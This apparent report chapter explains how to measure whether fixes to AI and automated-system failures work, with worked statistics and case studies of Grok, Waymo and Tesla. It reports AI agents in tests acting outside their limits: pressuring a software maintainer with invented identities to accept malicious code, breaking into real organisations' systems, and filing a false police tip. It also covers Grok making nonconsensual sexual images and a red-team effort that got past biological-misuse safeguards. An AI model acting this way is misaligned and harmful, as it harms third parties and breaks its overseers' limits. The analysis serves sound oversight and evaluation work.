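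Displacement could be more complete between chatbots than between forums, because a forum loses much of its value when its members scatter, while someone banned from one chatbot can immediately ask another the same question. Switching is harder for people who need an ability that only a few of the most capable models have. A ban may therefore do little to stop someone who wants an ordinary scam email, but much more to hinder someone who needs expert help with a complicated attack.

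Two AI companies could measure whether banned users move between their products by comparing coded lists of phone numbers or payment details, within the limits of privacy law. Suppose 20% of the users the first company bans open an account with the second within a month, compared with 5% of the first company's other users. The ban may have sent about 15% of the banned users to the second company. But people who misuse chatbots may try several of them anyway, so it would be fairer to compare the banned users with similar users the first company has not yet caught. The second company would also have to check whether the new arrivals misuse its product, because opening an account is not misuse.

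## Timing the response from detection to a confirmed fix

A fix that works, and that misusers cannot get round, may still arrive after most of the harm has happened. A company therefore also needs to measure its time to mitigation, which runs from a stated starting event to a stated end. Suppose that an update to the medicines chatbot makes it recommend some painkiller doses that are too high for children. The company later reconstructs the timeline:

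| Point | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 1 June | The chatbot gives its first wrong dose |
| First report | 19 June | A pharmacist emails the support desk |
| Detection | 1 July | Safety staff read the email and confirm the fault |
| Containment | 2 July | The company blocks questions that mention a child's age, which stops most of the wrong doses |
| Release of the fix | 3 July | A corrected model goes to 5% of users |
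| Full rollout | 17 July | Every user, in every app and country, has the corrected model |
| Confirmation | 31 July | Sampled conversations show that wrong doses have fallen by at least the planned amount |

The company could truthfully say that it released a fix within two days of detecting the fault. But full rollout came 28 days after the pharmacist's email, and evidence that the fix worked came 60 days after the first wrong dose.

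Measuring response time from detection makes a company that rarely looks for faults seem quick to respond, because it leaves out the time before anyone noticed the fault. Starting from the first report is easier for outsiders to check, since whoever sent the report also has the date. Starting from the first occurrence comes closest to measuring how long the fault affected users, but the company can find that date only by searching old conversations, and a wider search may turn up an earlier one.

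Confirmation can take a long time when the behaviour is rare. Suppose it occurs 30 times a month and the company can find every case. The company would need about seven weeks of data from before the fix and seven weeks from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the fix halved the number of cases. A fix that removed 90% of cases would be detectable in less than two weeks.

### Incidents that are still open

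Companies often report the average time they took to close an incident. That average leaves out the incidents they have not closed, which tend to be the hardest. In this invented list of ten, the days run from detection to a confirmed fix or, for open incidents, to today:

| Incident | Days | Status | Estimated share still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Closed | 90% |
| B | 2 | Closed | 80% |
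| C | 4 | Closed | 70% |
| D | 7 | Closed | 60% |
| E | 12 | Open | 60% |
| F | 18 | Closed | 48% |
| G | 30 | Closed | 36% |
| H | 45 | Open | 36% |
| I | 52 | Closed | 18% |
| J | 90 | Open | 18% |

The seven closed incidents took 16 days on average, with a median of 7. Including the open incidents at their current ages raises the average to 26 days, and that figure can only rise. The average for closed incidents also rises when the company closes a long-running one, so the team looks slower when it has made progress. Closing incident J, its hardest problem, tomorrow would raise that average by more than half.

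The last column uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers often use for trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends:

share unresolved = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

d₁ is the number of incidents that closed on the first day when any did, n₁ is the number still open just before then, and so on for later closures. The first four closures bring the share down to 60%. Incident E drops out of the calculation after day 12 because nobody knows yet how long it will last. That leaves five incidents when F closes on day 18, which brings the share to 60% × 4/5 = 48%. This is the first figure below half, so the estimated median is 18 days, compared with 7 for the closed incidents alone. With only ten incidents, the estimate is imprecise, and by one standard method the 95% interval for the median runs from 4 to 52 days.

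The method assumes that E has the same prospects as other incidents still open after 12 days. This is reasonable if E is open only because the company detected it 12 days ago. The assumption fails if the company stops tracking difficult incidents or marks them "won't fix", so those should stay listed as open while the risk remains.

The median also doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases take, so it wouldn't change if incident J stayed open for another year. High percentiles are better measures of these cases. The estimated 80th percentile is 52 days, and the 90th is more than 90 days. If every incident did the same harm per day, the three open ones would account for 56% of the harm since detection.

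Some closed incidents recur. If B's fault returned and the company finally fixed it 70 days after first detecting it, counting B as a 70-day incident would raise the estimated median from 18 days to 30. The company should also publish the share of closed incidents that recur within a fixed period, such as 90 days, leaving out those it closed too recently to judge. If it has closed 40 incidents, 20 of them more than 90 days ago, and 6 of those 20 recurred within 90 days of closing, the recurrence rate is 30%. Dividing by all 40 would understate the rate as 15%.

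### Harm that builds up during the delay

The harm done before a fix is the rate of harm added up over the delay. When the rate changes in steps, the sum is

harm = r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …

where r₁ is the number of harmful answers per day in the first stretch and t₁ is its length in days. If the chatbot gave 100 wrong children's doses a day, it gave 3,000 in the 30 days before detection. Detecting the fault a week earlier would have prevented 700 of them, while releasing the corrected model a day sooner would have prevented at most 100.

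A company can use the same sum to decide whether to release a quick, partial limit before the complete fix is ready. Suppose people find a wording that makes its chatbot forge prescriptions, and they obtain 100 a day. The company can put all its engineers on a complete fix, which will take 30 days. Or it can spend the first two days on a limit that stops 70% of the forgeries, but then the complete fix won't be ready until day 40.

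| Plan | Calculation | Forgeries after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Complete fix on day 30 | 30 × 100 | 3,000 |
| Partial limit on day 2, complete fix on day 40 | (2 × 100) + (38 × 30) | 1,340 |
| The same, but users get round the limit on day 9 | (2 × 100) + (7 × 30) + (31 × 100) | 3,510 |

If the limit holds, it is the better plan even though the complete fix comes ten days later, and it would remain better as long as that fix arrived by day 95. If users get around the limit within a week, the company would have done better to skip it. The company should also count the needless refusals over the same period, because a crude limit is easier to justify for two days than for 38.

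Delay does more harm when misuse is growing. If the wording spread online and each week brought twice as many forgeries as the week before, a four-week delay would allow five times as many forgeries as a two-week delay.

### What published response times measure

Three real cases show how little response times have in common:

| Case | Interval | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Within one business day | Report to OpenAI | Repair |
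| AI agents acting outside a British government test, 2026 | About one hour | Detection | Containment |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 2026 | 81 days | First occurrence | Police informed |

The first comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then found a way to exploit them by combining them with a hijack of the agent. The business day starts when CAISI reported this working attack, so it excludes the time the flaws had already existed and the time CAISI spent working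 out that they mattered.

OpenAI does not mention retesting the fix. The attack had worked about half the time, so one failed attempt afterwards would have been weak evidence that the fix worked. If the fix had changed nothing, ten attempts in a row would all fail only about once in 1,000 times.

In a separate project that year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. The work ran from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that reliably got past the whole system, and it set off many warnings while doing so. These retests provide much better evidence than a repair date, but they took months.

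AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, and within about an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

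The one-hour response was fast, but the agents' activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. AISI says it detected the activity late partly because it relied on general security monitoring and had nothing built to watch the test as it ran. Stopping the agents also didn't remove what they had already put online, some of which other agents had found and used during the test. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove that material.

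Other dates give longer intervals for the same incident. OpenAI (2026), whose model took 2 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, says AISI informed it on 3 August, six days after detection. AISI was still building tighter network controls and live monitoring when it published its report the next day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests by 23 October, 87 days after detection. AISI may have made that change much earlier, and the change alone does not show that the new monitoring works.

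The Philadelphia case took far longer to detect. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic when it filled in a police form, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. According to the police's account of the dates in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later.

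The police called this "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly 90% of the delay came before detection, so even if Anthropic had told the police on the day it found the tip, they would still have learned of it more than ten weeks after it was submitted. The delay did little damage in this case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also judges that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. If a tip like this had reached detectives, even a one-day delay could have done more harm than the 81-day delay did here.

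### Why speed targets need a second measure

If a company tells its staff to close every incident within seven days, they have a reason to choose whatever closes it fastest. Blocking the exact wording in a complaint may take an hour, while retraining takes weeks. Each way of meeting the target without reducing the risk calls for a different check:

| How staff could meet the target | What to publish beside it |
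|---|---|
| Block only the wording in the complaint | Share of new rewordings that the fix stops |
| Close the incident when the fix goes out | Share of closed incidents with a confirmed fall in prevalence |
| Close incidents that soon return | Share that recur within 90 days |
| Put off the hardest incidents | Number and age of open incidents, and the 90th percentile |
| Record detection late | Time from the first report |
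| Block far more than necessary | Share of harmless requests refused |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by building tools that blocked every case it had described when tested on those cases. This does not confirm a fix, because the builders knew the cases in advance and the tools may still miss new kinds of unwanted action. Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which contains the risk while the company gathers better evidence.

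Haste can also make the first count of cases too low. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other incidents as severe.

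Disclosing three incidents early was reasonable, since other companies running similar tests could check their own, but closing the investigation then would have left the fourth undiscovered. A company can both disclose early and keep investigating. It can set deadlines in hours or days for containment and for telling those affected, and keep the incident open until it has searched for other cases and confirmed the fix.

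## How outsiders checked the limits on Grok's image editing

Most of the methods described so far need the company's own records. In January 2026, journalists and campaigners had to judge a fix without those records, after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting sexualised images of real people on the social network X.

Grok has its own account on X. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask the account to alter it, and Grok would post the result in public. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that requests to undress people grew throughout December 2025. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, according to a count by Conger, Freedman and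 Thompson (2026) in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

X then limited the feature twice. Overnight on 8–9 January, it restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whoever asked and wherever they lived. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that, outside that account, Grok would refuse to generate such images only in places where they are illegal.

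### Counting the images on X

Because Grok's account posted in public, outsiders could collect its images and classify them. Four attempts produced very different figures:

| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | People in sexual positions, revealing clothing or fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
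| New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | One day's posts | Early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% |

The AI Forensics figure comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud collected images made for about 8,500 users, without filtering for content, and used one of Google's Gemini models to label them. Bouchaud then examined 100 images by hand and found that they confirmed the proportions. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so this check could have exposed large errors in the model's labelling but not small ones.

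CCDH, the campaign group that had also tested GPT-5, drew a random sample and scaled it up:

estimated total = (cases in the sample / sample size) × all images posted

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the result. With AI assistance, CCDH classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised. Grok had posted about 4.6 million images in those 11 days, which gives an estimated total of 3,002,712 sexualised images, with a sampling margin of about 30,000 either way. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which scales up to 23,338. This estimate is proportionally less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it is based on only 101 images.

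The New York Times used one model to find images of women and another to decide whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper's 41% of 4.4 million images is about 1.8 million, 1.2 million fewer than CCDH's total. Chance explains almost none of that gap. CCDH's longer period explains about 90,000 images, and the rest comes from what each group counted. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same was true of CCDH's images, leaving out men and boys would lower its share from 65% to about 53%. The remaining 12-point difference is probably because the newspaper was more cautious about counting an image as sexualised.

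*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports Oh's count of about 6,700 images an hour. CCDH's total works out at about 11,400 an hour, or 190 a minute. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a much lower estimate from Copyleaks, an AI detection company, of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks called this estimate conservative, and it covered only the images the company observed that day, the first of the surge. Because these estimates differ so much, comparing one group's figure from before a fix with another group's figure from after it would reveal very little about the fix's effect.

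Neither of the two large totals measures consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH cautioned it had not examined the original photos or the prompts. A picture that someone requested of themselves in swimwear would therefore count as a case. The totals would also leave out an edit that removed a Muslim woman's hijab, which AI Forensics regards as a form of the same abuse.

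Indirect evidence suggests that many of the people pictured had not agreed to the edits. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. But these figures cover every kind of request to Grok, and only about a quarter of the posts clearly asked for an image. To estimate how often people had consented, researchers would have to read a random sample of the exchanges that led to sexualised images and see who had posted each photo and who had asked for the change, though some cases would still be unclear.

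### What caused the fall

AI Forensics sampled the account again on 13–14 January and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of images, down from 53%. It concluded that X had put some safeguards in place. The brief doesn't include the size of the second sample, but unless that sample was tiny, a fall this large probably reflects a real change in the account's output.

The dates make it difficult to say what caused the change between the samples. X announced the block on revealing edits on 14 January, so much of the second sample probably predates the announcement, though X may have switched the block on before announcing it. The paywall, which had been in place for several days, may also have caused much of the change.

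A paywall can lower the share of sexualised images even if Grok refuses nothing, because it changes who is asking. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, accounted for 22% of image generations before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose that 10% of the images made for verified users had always shown people in minimal attire, compared with 65% of those made for everyone else. The overall share before the paywall would have been

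(0.22 × 10%) + (0.78 × 65%) = 53%

and it would have dropped to 10% as soon as the others lost access. These two rates are invented, and verified users may well have behaved just as badly. One woman whom users had targeted told Nolan that many of the accounts involved were already verified. AI Forensics could settle the point by comparing verified users' images from before the paywall with verified users' images from after it.

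The share also doesn't show how many such images Grok posted. Before Musk's post, Grok's account produced about 35,000 images a day, of which 53%, or about 18,000, showed people in minimal attire. During the surge it produced about 490,000 a day. At that pace, a 10% share would still have meant 49,000 such images a day, more than twice as many as before the surge. But the number of images fell significantly after the paywall, according to Conger and colleagues. If only the verified users' 22% of images had remained, a 10% share would have meant about 11,000 a day. The actual number depends on how many images Grok posted on 13 and 14 January, which the brief does not give.

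The baseline also has a weakness, because six of its eight days came before Musk's post, so it partly describes a smaller group of users than the one X was trying to restrain. If the share had risen by the first week of January, as the CCDH and Oh figures suggest, it then fell more steeply than AI Forensics reported. But some of the newcomers probably came for the spectacle and would have lost interest even without a limit.

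After the limits took effect, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still edited some images to show women in less revealing swimwear and other close-fitting clothes. Whether those images count as failures depends on how failure is defined, and a grader looking for bikinis and underwear would pass many of them.

The limits also applied only to new images, so the removal of old ones is a separate fix that has to be measured separately. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Scaling that up the way CCDH scaled its totals gives about 6,700 images.

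### Grok's own website and app

The public reply account was only one way to use Grok. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that when the paywall took effect, the standalone app still let people make pictures without a subscription. In January, Horvath found for NBC News that the reply account appeared to be restricted, but the app, the website and the Grok tab inside X could still remove clothing from photos of people who had not consented.

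AI Forensics also looked beyond X. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that on 19 January the organisation analysed 2,000 conversations between users and Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some depicted politicians, and some depicted people who may have been minors, which AI Forensics reported to the French authorities. With Wired, it had found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit material than the account on X.

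This is strong evidence that the limits on X did not cover everything Grok could do. It does not show that misuse moved from X to Grok's website and app, because AI Forensics and Wired first reported the explicit material there on 7 January, before either limit. Calculating the displacement quotient would require counts from the website and app before and after the limits, which only xAI has.

The 2,000 conversations also don't show what most people use Grok for. Outsiders can usually read a private conversation only if its user has shared a link to it, and people do not share at random. Suppose Grok holds a million conversations, 20,000 of them sexual. Users share 5% of the sexual ones, perhaps to show them off in a forum, and 0.02% of the rest. Researchers who collect every shared link will find 1,000 sexual conversations and 196 others, so 84% of their sample will be sexual, compared with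 2% of all conversations.

A successful fix also has only a weak effect on a sample like this. If the number of sexual conversations halved to 10,000 and people's sharing habits stayed the same, the sample would contain 500 sexual conversations and 198 others. The share of sexual conversations would fall only from 84% to 72%. It might not fall at all if researchers kept finding old links, since a conversation public on 19 January may contain images from before the limits. Researchers can reduce this last problem by counting only conversations created after the fix.

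### The Reuters retest

*Grok still produces sexualized images*, a Reuters report carried by the Irish Examiner, describes a test by six male and three female reporters in the United States and Britain. They gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the subjects had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

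| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had also told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests every time.

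A retest like this can show that a failure is still possible. One clear case is enough, and Reuters found 74. The retest also avoided the consent problem that affects the large counts, because every request stated that the subject had not agreed. Three rival chatbots refused, so xAI could hardly argue that no chatbot can recognise such requests.

The 82% is the share of the reporters' test requests that Grok fulfilled, and they chose requests that a safe system ought to refuse. How often Grok makes such images in ordinary use also depends on how often users make similar requests. At the same rate, Grok would produce about 8 abusive images per 10,000 requests if 1 request in 1,000 were of this kind, and 820 if 1 in 10 were.

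The retest cannot show whether the January limits improved the chatbot either, because Reuters had not tried the same requests before the limits were introduced. The lower rate in the second batch is weak evidence of progress, since the 95% interval for the change, treating the requests as independent, runs from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 32. xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between the batches, and repeatedly answered Reuters' detailed questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

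Grok produced no sexualised image of the subject in 24 cases, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error message or showed a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. Some of these failures may have been due to safeguards, and others may have been ordinary faults that could disappear with the next software update. Testers should record these failures separately from refusals.

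A retest that finds no safeguard failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. On 20 January, between the two Reuters batches, Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image and got a refusal. Grok added that xAI had blocked such images and that users could not reliably make them. If the true success rate for such requests was 82%, a single request would fail about one time in six. Even if all 55 requests in the first Reuters batch had failed, a true success rate of up to about 5% would have been plausible. Grok's description of its own safeguards is not evidence that they work, because a language model can produce such a statement whether or not it is true.

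### Later checks and the regulators

Months after the January pledge, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexualised images of real women that users had posted to X over the previous month. That count is a minimum because it includes only the images its journalists found, whereas CCDH's figure of 3 million in 11 days is an estimated total based on a random sample. The review shows that the problem had not ended, but it doesn't show how large the problem still was, so comparing the two figures can't establish how much it had improved.

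In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including images of celebrities and an elected American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Because these images may date from before the limits, finding them is evidence about removal and does not prove that Grok would still make them.

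Regulators can demand records that journalists lack, but by early December 2026 neither of the two main investigations of X had led to published findings on whether the limits worked. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its case on 12 January. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom's case page, last updated on 14 October, says that Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to illegal content and is still gathering evidence. Ofcom also found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

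Ofcom's case also leaves out image creation by the standalone Grok service, where Reuters found the most to criticise. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because of the way British law treats chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation that covers both X and xAI.

The European Commission began its investigation of X on 26 January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. X therefore published no baseline of its own for judging the January limits.

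### A procedure for outside groups

An outside group can avoid most of these problems if it starts collecting data before the company acts. Getting access to the data may be the hardest part. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier collection of data from X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Outsiders can also get data from an analytics company that collects posts, as The New York Times did for its counts.

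1. List every route to the feature, such as the public account, the app and the website, and write down what will count as a case. Decide separately how to judge consent.
2. Take a random sample of public outputs every day, and record the total number posted that day. Continue for several weeks after the last announced limit.
3. Use the same grader throughout. Have people label a few hundred randomly chosen outputs from before the fix and as many from after it. With 400, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 5 percentage points.
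4. Publish the daily number of cases as well as their share, and give both separately for paying and non-paying users, so that a paywall cannot pass for a filter.
5. Put a fixed set of requests to every route before the fix, just after it and some months later, with several attempts at each. Use only photos of adult testers who have agreed, and never test for images of children. Take legal advice first, because Britain, for one, has made it a crime to request some images of this kind.
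6. Put the same requests to rival products on the same days. Record images, refusals, errors and silence as four separate results.
7. Check at intervals whether the harmful posts from the first samples are still online. Report suspected images of child abuse to a hotline at once, and do not keep copies.
8. Publish the dates, sample sizes and margins of error, name the routes that the group could not sample, and ask the company for its figures on those.

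## How regulators check that a remedy worked

Journalists could show that Grok still made abusive images, but they could not demand xAI's records. The American car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can demand records from the companies it regulates. It can also open a recall query to investigate whether a company's earlier remedy was adequate, which can lead to a new or wider recall. A software recall is usually an update that the cars download, so it closely resembles a fix to a chatbot. NHTSA has opened recall queries on Waymo's driverless taxis and Tesla's Autopilot.

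### Waymo and the school buses

Passing a stopped school bus with its stop arm out is illegal throughout the United States. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the news and began investigating on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so the agency thought earlier cases were likely.

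Waymo explained the fault to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the way and move off too soon. Waymo sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In the report, Waymo mentions "successful validation" but gives no results from it.

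Waymo did not call this a recall at first. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo decided on 2 December to file a recall and filed it on 10 December. The filing mattered later because a recall query examines the remedy for a recall.

Waymo's report linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. But school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The report omits at least seven of these. Some of the seven may have had other causes, which the correction might not have removed.

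### Violations per school week

According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The camera company's staff filter the footage and school police decide what counts as a violation, so the district could measure violations without relying on Waymo.

In its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD complained of 1.5 violations a week. Five violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. But Waymo kept updating cars until 17 November, so those five belong to neither the baseline nor the follow-up.

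More violations followed. Fox Business's *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes one on 1 December. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, though 13 December is probably an error because it was a Saturday. Federal investigators have added one from 14 January. The table leaves out one week for Thanksgiving and two for the winter holiday, and its week counts are approximate.

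| Period | Violations | School weeks | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August–4 November (baseline) | 14 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 5–17 November (rollout) | 5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 18 November–16 January (after the fix) | 6 | 5.8 | 1.0 |

The rate after the fix was 19% below the baseline. Assuming the violations were independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 70% to more than a doubling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate, the district would have needed about 37 school weeks of data, roughly a full school year, both before and after the fix.

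Two likely biases make the fix look less effective than it was. Waymo may have driven more in Austin in the winter than in the autumn. If it drove 50% more, a 19% fall in violations per week would be a 46% fall per mile. The district may also have missed more violations early on. Its bus drivers had reported none, and it looked for Waymo cars in its footage only after the Atlanta incident, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. If the district found only 80% of the early violations but all the later ones, the true fall was 35% per week.

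The best denominator is the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for this count for each vehicle.

Knowing how often Waymo's cars encounter stopped school buses would also help to test the company's own claims. When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January it told Fox 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement", without giving a rate. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, responded to the comparison with human drivers by noting that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. But Waymo is one owner with many cars, so it would receive repeat citations even if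 each car drove better than most people. Its 24 violations were about 0.3% of the more than 7,000 the district had issued to all vehicles. Waymo's record would be better than average only if its cars accounted for more than that share of encounters with stopped buses.

### A violation with a different cause

The violation on 12 January shows how the same failure can still happen in another way after a fix. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

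The software did stop, so a test of the software alone might have counted this as a success, even though the children were still exposed to a violation. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars, and further violations followed. A short test in a car park is unlikely to include a mistake by a remote assistant, and it cannot reproduce every street layout.

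In the meantime, the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, which would have prevented most encounters with the district's buses, whatever the cause of the violations. Waymo declined, but it accepted temporary limits for two other faults in 2026. NHTSA recorded tighter weather restrictions while Waymo worked on a software fault that could let its cars drive into floodwater, and restrictions on freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones.

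### What the federal investigations have found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order a recall. It opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the board later added a violation from 25 March. The board has published preliminary facts but has not determined a cause. Safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

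NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

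A fix can reduce risk even if most incidents happen after it. Waymo widely released the faulty software in mid-September, about nine weeks before the fix finished rolling out, and the following year contained about 34 school weeks. If there had been 40 incidents in the nine weeks and 60 in the 34, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 60%. Outsiders cannot calculate the real change because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes, the agency's filing marks the total as confidential.

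Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March, as St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If Austin's cameras and police were working as before, this would be much better evidence than the winter figures. At the baseline rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 14 violations in the first 11 weeks of the new school year. Finding none would put the upper limit on the weekly rate at about 0.27, roughly a fifth of the baseline. But a citation depends on someone reviewing the footage and posting the notice, so citations could fall even if violations did not. Even a real fall in violations might be due to changes Waymo made after November 2025.

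### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles and promised an update to improve the system's controls and make it clearer when Autopilot was on.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the remedy had reached 89.7% of the recalled cars in the first quarterly report and 98.8% by the end of 2025. These figures are good evidence that the fix was in place, but owners had to switch on part of it themselves, and drivers could easily switch that part off again. If only half of the owners used that part, it would have been active in about 49% of the cars.

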